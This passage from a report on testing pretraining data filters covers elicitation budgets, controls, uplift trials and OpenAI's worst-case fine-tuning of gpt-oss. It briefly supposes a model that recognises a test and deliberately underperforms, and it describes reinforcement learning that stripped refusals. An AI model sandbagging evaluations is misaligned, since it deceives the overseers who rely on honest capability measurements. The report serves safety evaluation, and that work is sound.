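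METR uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model usually finishes much faster than a person. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure.

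An expert's baseline time also limits how much work a filter can add. If an expert can do a task alone in three hours, the filter can't make it take much longer, because the expert can stop using the model. If the unfiltered model would have cut the work to half an hour, the filter can multiply this expert's time by at most about six. A novice who could never do the task alone has no such limit.

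METR's baseline times are inexact because they leave out failed attempts and rely on estimates for some tasks that nobody completed reliably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the baseline times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR thinks its times are too long for professionals who already know the project, because its contractors start each task with little context.

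Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always much harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for them, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. A filter that cut a model's horizon from 30 minutes to 3 would therefore remove much less ability than one that cut it from five hours to 30 minutes, although both are tenfold reductions.

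### Crossing models with users

A tester could measure how many human hours a filter adds for novices and for experts by randomly assigning people in each group to a filtered model, an otherwise identical unfiltered model, or the internet alone. The table shows invented results, in hours worked per success.

| User | Internet only | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Cost multiplier of the filter |
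|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 250 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Expert | 15 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |

Comparing the two models within a row isolates the filter's effect on one kind of user. In this example, the filter quadruples the novices' hours and adds only a fifth to the experts'. Comparing novices with experts on the same model shows how much expertise reduces the hours, which is by a factor of 5 with the unfiltered model and almost 17 with the filtered one. The internet-only groups show whether the filtered model still helps at all. Here it saves novices 50 of the 250 hours they need with the internet alone.

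The ratio of the two multipliers, 4 / 1.2 = 3.3, measures how far expertise makes up for the missing data. It is the hardest figure to estimate because it combines the errors of four groups. With 10 successes in each group, its 95 percent interval would run from just under 1 to about 11.5.

The two models need the same post-training and refusal policy, as in any comparison of twins. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students with GPT-4, but gave the experts a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Model access improved accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their model answered more questions.

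A trial comparing filtered and unfiltered models would be easier to blind than the existing trials. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model has no placebo, so their participants knew whether they had one. Filtered and unfiltered models can share the same interface, and the tester needn't tell participants which model they have, though some experts would probably work it out from the answers.

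#### Practice and borrowed knowledge

Testers need fewer people if each person uses both models, on different tasks, because large differences in skill between people then don't affect the comparison. Zhang and colleagues similarly had 10 of their novices alternate between working with and without models. But people get better with practice. Suppose that a task takes someone 10 hours with the unfiltered model and 20 with the filtered one, and that practice cuts the time for the second task by 30 percent. A person who starts with the filtered model takes 20 hours and then 7, so the ratio of filtered to unfiltered time is 2.9. A person who starts with the unfiltered model takes 10 hours and then 14, a ratio of 1.4. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 2, the true value, so giving half of the participants each order corrects for practice.

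That correction fails if people who use the unfiltered model first learn the removed subject itself from it. They then bring those facts to the filtered model, an advantage that people who use the models in the other order don't have. Giving each person only one model avoids the problem but requires a larger trial.

Experts already have the knowledge that a filtered model lacks. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect on a long virology task for which they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58 percent without models and 53 percent with them, and the team suspects this was because participants could read the paper instead of searching the literature. The result is less certain because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. An expert who puts the right fact in the prompt likewise supplies what the filtered model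 is missing, as researchers do in an open-book test. If the expert then succeeds, a tester can't credit the model with recovering the fact, and needs to compare the result with the internet-only group's to see whether the model contributed anything.

The opposite mistake is to test only novices and apply their multiplier to everyone. In the invented table, a filter that looks strong against novices barely delays experts, who may be the more capable attackers. A team with one expert and several novices would probably have results closer to the expert row, because the expert has to supply each missing fact only once.

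The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model for participants to use is straightforward. A suitable filtered model, if one existed, would therefore add little to the cost of a trial already under way. Even the unfiltered models in the published pairs are too small to be much use in a laboratory. In a trial of such a pair, participants using either model would probably do about as well as people with only the internet, so the filter would appear to add no hours.

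## Do evaluators try too little, and which way does the error run?

A tester who gives a filtered model one attempt per question, a few hundred tokens and a generic prompt will usually get a low score, and the test itself may be part of the reason. Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, retries or further training, and under-elicitation is too little of that effort. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless it includes the elicitation used. It cites an observation by Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, that models which fail without tools or examples often succeed once testers try harder.

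The published comparisons of filtered and unfiltered models mostly used single attempts. Apart from lucky guesses and grading mistakes, such a weak test can only understate what a model can do, so filtered models may be less safe than their scores suggest. But a filter's protection is measured against an otherwise identical unfiltered model, and a weak test lowers that model's score too. The test overstates the protection if it lowers the filtered model's score more than the unfiltered model's, and understates it if the reverse is true.

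### Two ways a small budget can mislead

The table shows two invented cases. In illustration A, the tester raises the number of attempts per task from 10 to 1,000. In illustration B, the tester raises the length of each attempt from 10,000 to 10 million tokens.

| | Unfiltered, small budget | Filtered, small budget | Gap (points) | Unfiltered, large budget | Filtered, large budget | Gap (points) |
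|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration A | 90% | 10% | 80 | about 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Illustration B | 0% | 0% | 0 | 60% | 0% | 60 |

In illustration A, a test capped at 10 attempts overstates the protection. The filter appears to stop nine tasks out of ten, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts completes 70 percent of the tasks. In illustration B, the small test understates the protection. Both models fail every task, so the filter appears to do nothing, although it blocks every task that its unfiltered twin can solve with a larger budget. A developer who relied on that test might drop a useful filter or conclude that the unfiltered model was safe to release.

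The direction of the error also depends on how protection is measured. In illustration A, a test that stops at 10 attempts overstates the protection in percentage points but gives only a very weak lower bound on how many times as many attempts the filtered model needs as its twin. If the twin has the same chance of success on every task, it needs about five attempts to reach 70 percent, while the filtered model needs 1,000, or about 190 times as many. A tester who stopped at 10 would know only that the ratio was more than 2.

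Testing a model that is too weak has much the same effect as testing with too small a budget. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 36.3 percent on their cloze test, where chance is 25 percent, so even a perfect filter could have lowered the score by only about 11 points. Tulu-3 8B, an open model of similar size, scored 49.8 percent on the same questions, so a filter could have lowered its score by up to about 25 points. It probably scored higher because its developers had trained it on far more data.

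### Unequal effort

Testers can also unintentionally put more effort into one model than the other. This usually happens when they write and refine the prompts on the unfiltered model, which gives useful answers, and then run the same prompts on the filtered one.

Prompts that suit one model often don't suit another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier findings that the best prompt templates don't carry over even between models of the same family. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while leaving the others on their defaults changed the rankings. Giving the others their worst prompts instead could move any model into first place, including the one that had been last.

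In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better prompt raises the scores of ordinary language models. They ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks, with a standard prompt and four alternatives. Using the best prompt for each model raised scores by 6 points on average, with gains ranging from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for the much smaller Qwen3 4B. The models' rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On a set of medical calculations, o3 Mini scored 34 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21 percent with the standard prompt, but the two were about level when each had its best prompt.

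If a tester's prompts gave an unfiltered model the larger of those gains and its filtered twin the smaller, they would create a spurious gap of about 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues found a gap of about that size on multiple-choice questions, and Chen and colleagues found one of only 3 points. But twins are much more alike than the six models in this study, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

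Missing post-training can create the same problem. A filter that removes scientific documents may also remove exam questions, so a filtered model might do badly because it has seen fewer tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by fine-tuning both models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with their keyword filter. On the hazardous-subject questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6 to 45.6 percent and the filtered model from 33.9 to 35.8. The gap stayed at almost 10 points, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacked knowledge and not just practice with the format. The check didn't cover long reasoning, tools or retries.

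Rathi and Radford also gave their largest filtered and unfiltered models the same instruction tuning before asking them questions. They regard raw loss as a "privileged" measure because token filtering acts directly on the loss for medical words and could raise that loss without removing as much usable knowledge.

A filtered model may also fail because it doesn't understand the question. In one version of token filtering, Rathi and Radford replaced every word flagged as medical with a placeholder, so the model rarely saw those words. On common health questions, answers from models trained with token filtering were about a quarter as relevant and coherent as their unfiltered twin's. Keyword filters have a milder form of this effect. O'Brien and colleagues' list of 6,178 terms includes words as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "coronaviruses".

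A user could fix much of this with a glossary. A tester can simulate that by giving both models definitions of the terms in the question, without the answer, and scoring them with and without the definitions. If the filtered model's score jumps, the filter had mostly removed vocabulary, which a user can easily replace.

The format of a question affects whether a model can retrieve a fact, even when the model knows the words. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts during a model's training. After a fact first became retrievable in one format, the researchers checked whether it was also retrievable in the others by the time they expected. This was true in 72 percent of cases for multiple-choice questions but only 32 percent for sentence completion. A filtered model that fails to retrieve a fact in one format may therefore still hold it.

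### What equal effort requires

Equal effort means running the same search for good prompts separately on each model. The tester tries the same number of candidate prompts on both, with the same token budget, tools and post-training, picks the best prompt for each using practice tasks, and then scores both models on tasks that weren't used to choose the prompts. Fine-tuning attacks also need equal effort on both models. The comparison by Rosati and colleagues didn't meet this standard because it sped up recovery only for the filtered model.

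Even an identical search can favour the twin. One of Aali and colleagues' methods collects a model's own successful answers and puts up to three of them into the prompt as examples. If a filtered model never succeeds on the removed subject, this method has no examples to add. The tester can partly correct for this by tuning the filtered model's prompts on a neighbouring subject that the filter left alone, adding the twin's best prompts to the candidates, and using partial credit to tell bad prompts from slightly better ones.

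The search can be simple. In Aali and colleagues' tests, telling models to reason step by step raised the average score across models and benchmarks from 61.4 to 66.2 percent, and more complex methods raised it only to 66.3. One of those complex methods lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on a general reasoning benchmark from 64.7 to 56.5 percent, so a tester who uses the same prompting method for every model can lower some models' scores.

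### What a failure proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how far a failed attempt to find a harmful ability should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester runs n independent trials and all of them fail. Let q1 be the chance that one trial finds the ability in a model that has it, and q0 the chance that one trial seems to find it in a model that lacks it, for example through a lucky guess or a grading mistake. Then

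Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Λ is the chance that a trial fails on a model with the ability, divided by the chance that it fails on a model without it. The tester multiplies the prior odds that the model has the ability by Λ, so if Λ is near 1, the failures barely change those odds.

If a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a filtered model has kept some ability, one failed trial with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and lowers that probability to 10 percent. A weak procedure that finds the ability only one time in twenty has q1 = 0.05. If q0 = 0, one failure then gives Λ = 0.95 and lowers the probability only to 49 percent. The tester would need 43 such failures to learn as much as from one failure in the first case.

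A high success rate does not by itself make a procedure informative. With q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.85, the procedure usually reports success whether or not the model has the capability, and one failure lowers the probability that it does only to 40 percent. Retries on multiple-choice questions create a similar problem, because a guesser with enough tries will nearly always hit the right answer.

The tester can't measure q1 on the filtered model, since nobody knows yet whether it has the ability. They have to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them, and that without this rate a failure can't be weighed as evidence.

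It also matters what counts as a trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. Repeated attempts with similar prompts also carry less information than their number suggests. When attempts come in groups of size m with correlation ρ inside each group, the effective number is roughly

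n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 attempts are made up of 25 with each of 40 prompts, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 294 independent attempts. If all of them fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1 percent, compared with the 0.3 percent that the rule of three gives for 1,000 independent attempts.

Kaur's values for q1 and q0 are illustrative and were not measured on real procedures, and q0 is particularly hard to estimate. The method also assumes that the control and the tested model respond to the procedure in the same way. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would break that assumption, though this is more of a concern for leading models than for the small twins used in filtering research.

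### The twin as a control

The unfiltered twin is the obvious positive control. If it answers most of the questions under the test's prompts, format and budget, the procedure can bring out facts that a model remembers, and the filtered model's failure is evidence that it remembers them less well.

But the twin shows only that the procedure can detect an ability as strong as the twin's. If the twin succeeds on 20 percent of attempts, a trial of ten attempts has an 89 percent chance of at least one success. If the filtered model succeeds on 0.2 percent of attempts, that chance is only 2 percent. Ten failures are therefore strong evidence that the filtered model is not as good as its twin, but almost no evidence against its being a hundred times weaker, and a persistent user could still exploit a model that weak. Testers could measure how weak an ability the procedure can detect by using weaker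 controls, such as copies of the filtered model fine-tuned on a small share of the removed text.

The unfiltered twin's success doesn't show that the token budget is large enough for the filtered model to work out an answer. The twin may recall the answer within 200 tokens, which makes a limit of 5,000 look generous, but the filtered model might need 500,000 tokens to derive it.

A second control could be a harmless task whose solution the filtered model has to derive. When the developer removes the hazardous text, they could also remove all writing on a few harmless algorithms, as Zhao, Luo and colleagues did by unlearning. The tester would then ask the filtered model to solve programming problems that need those algorithms, using the same prompts, tools and budget as in the main test. A program can check the answers. The algorithms should range from easy to hard to derive, so that the results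 show how difficult a derivation the procedure can elicit. The table shows how to interpret a failure on the hazardous proxy task.

| Twin recalls the removed facts | Filtered model derives the harmless algorithms | What the filtered model's failure on the proxy task shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It can't easily recall the result, or derive it if the derivation is about as hard as the controls |
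| Yes | No | It can't easily recall the result, but a larger budget might let it derive it |
| No | Yes or no | Very little about recall, because the test may have missed remembered facts |

This control's main disadvantage is that it requires a new pretraining run. A cheaper version uses a puzzle with invented rules that no training text could have covered, and the prompt gives those rules in full. It tests whether the budget allows enough reasoning, but not whether the model can rebuild a missing piece of a real subject. Neither version helps with facts that don't follow from anything the model knows.

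### How much elicitation adds

Early estimates of the gains from elicitation were large. In 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* collected published results for methods that improve a finished model. It estimated each method's compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training computation that would improve performance by the same amount. Most gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. Showing the model a few solved examples gave a gain of over 26-fold on one language benchmark, and asking it to think step by step gave over 9-fold on many. Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers gave over 26-fold on a mathematics benchmark, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. When a method involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

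The researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their figures also come from models that needed prompting to reason. Developers now train models to reason, so part of the earlier gain is already built in. This probably explains why o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in Aali and colleagues' test, gained the least from better prompts.

More recent work, such as the AI Security Institute's study of inference scaling, measures gains directly on current models and plots them against the budget. In that study, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer multiplied its success rate by 1.11 on FrontierMath and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. They deliberately used simple methods, so these gains are closer to lower bounds than to the most that elicitation could achieve.

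For filters, the difference between kinds of task probably matters more than the average gain. In Aali and colleagues' tests, better prompts helped models most on reasoning and calculation, and much less on finding errors in medical notes. The team attributes the smaller gain to gaps in knowledge. If so, better prompts would help a filtered model little with facts it never read, and considerably more with tasks it can partly work out. In O'Brien and colleagues' check, the closest thing to a direct measurement on twins, practice with the format added the same 2 points to both.

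### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The most heavily resourced published attempt to elicit dangerous abilities from a filtered model is probably OpenAI's. Before the company released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars, and who could collect specialist data but could not train such a model from scratch.

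They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. A low score can be misleading. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent. The fine-tuned version still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and below OpenAI's o3 on every biology test in the main set except one, where it led by a point.

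According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" danger level in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The study can't show that filtering withstands a million-dollar attack, because OpenAI did not train an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison. OpenAI had reused the filters it built for GPT-4o, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved, found similar scores in biology, and concluded that the reduction had little effect. But o4-mini is a different model, and they don't say whether its data had gone through the hazard filters.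 The comparison is therefore evidence about halving general biology text, and only indirect evidence about removing hazardous text.

The attack also left out the most obvious way to undo a filter, which is to train the model on the documents the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that such training might have raised the model's abilities further. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model's accessible behaviours more likely from training that gives it new ones, and argues that reinforcement learning which keeps a model close to its starting point may only do the former. By that distinction, the OpenAI team mostly tested how well they could bring out what gpt-oss already knew or could look up, whereas training on the removed documents would have given it new knowledge.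 The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, but a tester should report the resources needed for each kind of training separately, because the second kind also requires obtaining the documents.

The evidence on retries is thin. For one multiple-choice biology test, the team sampled several answers and took the most common, and accuracy didn't improve with more samples. A majority vote can't pick out a rare right answer, though, so this doesn't show that retries are useless to someone who can check answers. For hacking, the team measured pass@k and fitted the curve

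pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α allows for attempts that fail for the same reasons. If α is 0.5, for example, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fit implies that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges.

The hacking tests also included simulated computer networks, on which every model scored zero unless the team gave it hints. The team had no positive control, meaning a model known to succeed on these networks, so the zeros could be due to either the models or the setup. Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model often gave up promising approaches too early and managed its time badly, and they acknowledge that a better program around the model might have helped.

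OpenAI chose to fine-tune gpt-oss but not the other companies' open-weight models it was compared with, and says that this underestimates what those models could do. The comparison was meant to test whether gpt-oss would add to the danger, so this error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison and the decision to release it more cautious. If a filtering study put more work into the unfiltered model than the filtered one, the same kind of error would make the filter look more effective than it is.

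METR (2025) reviewed the experiments before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR asked for plots of performance against inference budget in both biology and hacking, and it reports that OpenAI provided them for one evaluation. METR also asked for a clear statement of the attacker's resources and for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, to distinguish what the model won't do from what it can't do, and OpenAI published both.

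### Whose budget should a test model?

A developer can reply that evaluators could always put more effort into elicitation. Someone with unlimited money and time could get almost anything out of any model, or do without one, but real misusers have limited money and time. A test with a million-dollar budget is therefore a poor guide to what a lone amateur could do.

The reply is sound, but it supports stating a budget more than choosing a small one. In illustration A, 10 percent is the right answer for a user who can make 10 attempts, and 70 percent for one who can make 1,000. McFadyen and colleagues likewise say that the upper end of their curves describes well-resourced actors and the lower end describes people with fewer resources. A useful result would include the number of attempts, tokens, money and hours, along with whether the user has the weights, knows the subject and can check answers.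 For example, a tester might report that a novice with $5,000 and no access to the weights completed 3 of 50 proxy tasks with the filtered model and 40 with its unfiltered twin.

Failed attempts also carry risks that an ordinary test leaves out. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of tries may be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws on their own computer, but would probably deter someone attacking a live system, where each failure risks detection. A company that keeps its model's weights private can likewise notice a user who asks for the same thing a thousand times, but someone running an open-weight model at home avoids that monitoring.

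Open weights weaken the argument from small budgets in another way, because only one person has to pay for the elicitation. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published several open models with the refusals removed. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out a related case, in which a biology start-up retrains the model at great expense and releases the result for others, including amateurs, to build on. For open-weight models, the relevant budget may therefore be that of the richest group likely to share its work, plus whatever the amateur adds.

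The same money also buys more attempts as prices fall. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye estimated, $50 that buys 10 attempts today will buy about 1,700 in two years, provided the user can switch to newer models that are cheaper and filtered equally well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* proposed leaving a "safety buffer" for future gains from elicitation by starting protective measures below the level of ability considered dangerous. The equivalent for a filter is to test it with a much larger budget than today's likely misuser has, particularly before releasing weights, because a release can't be undone.
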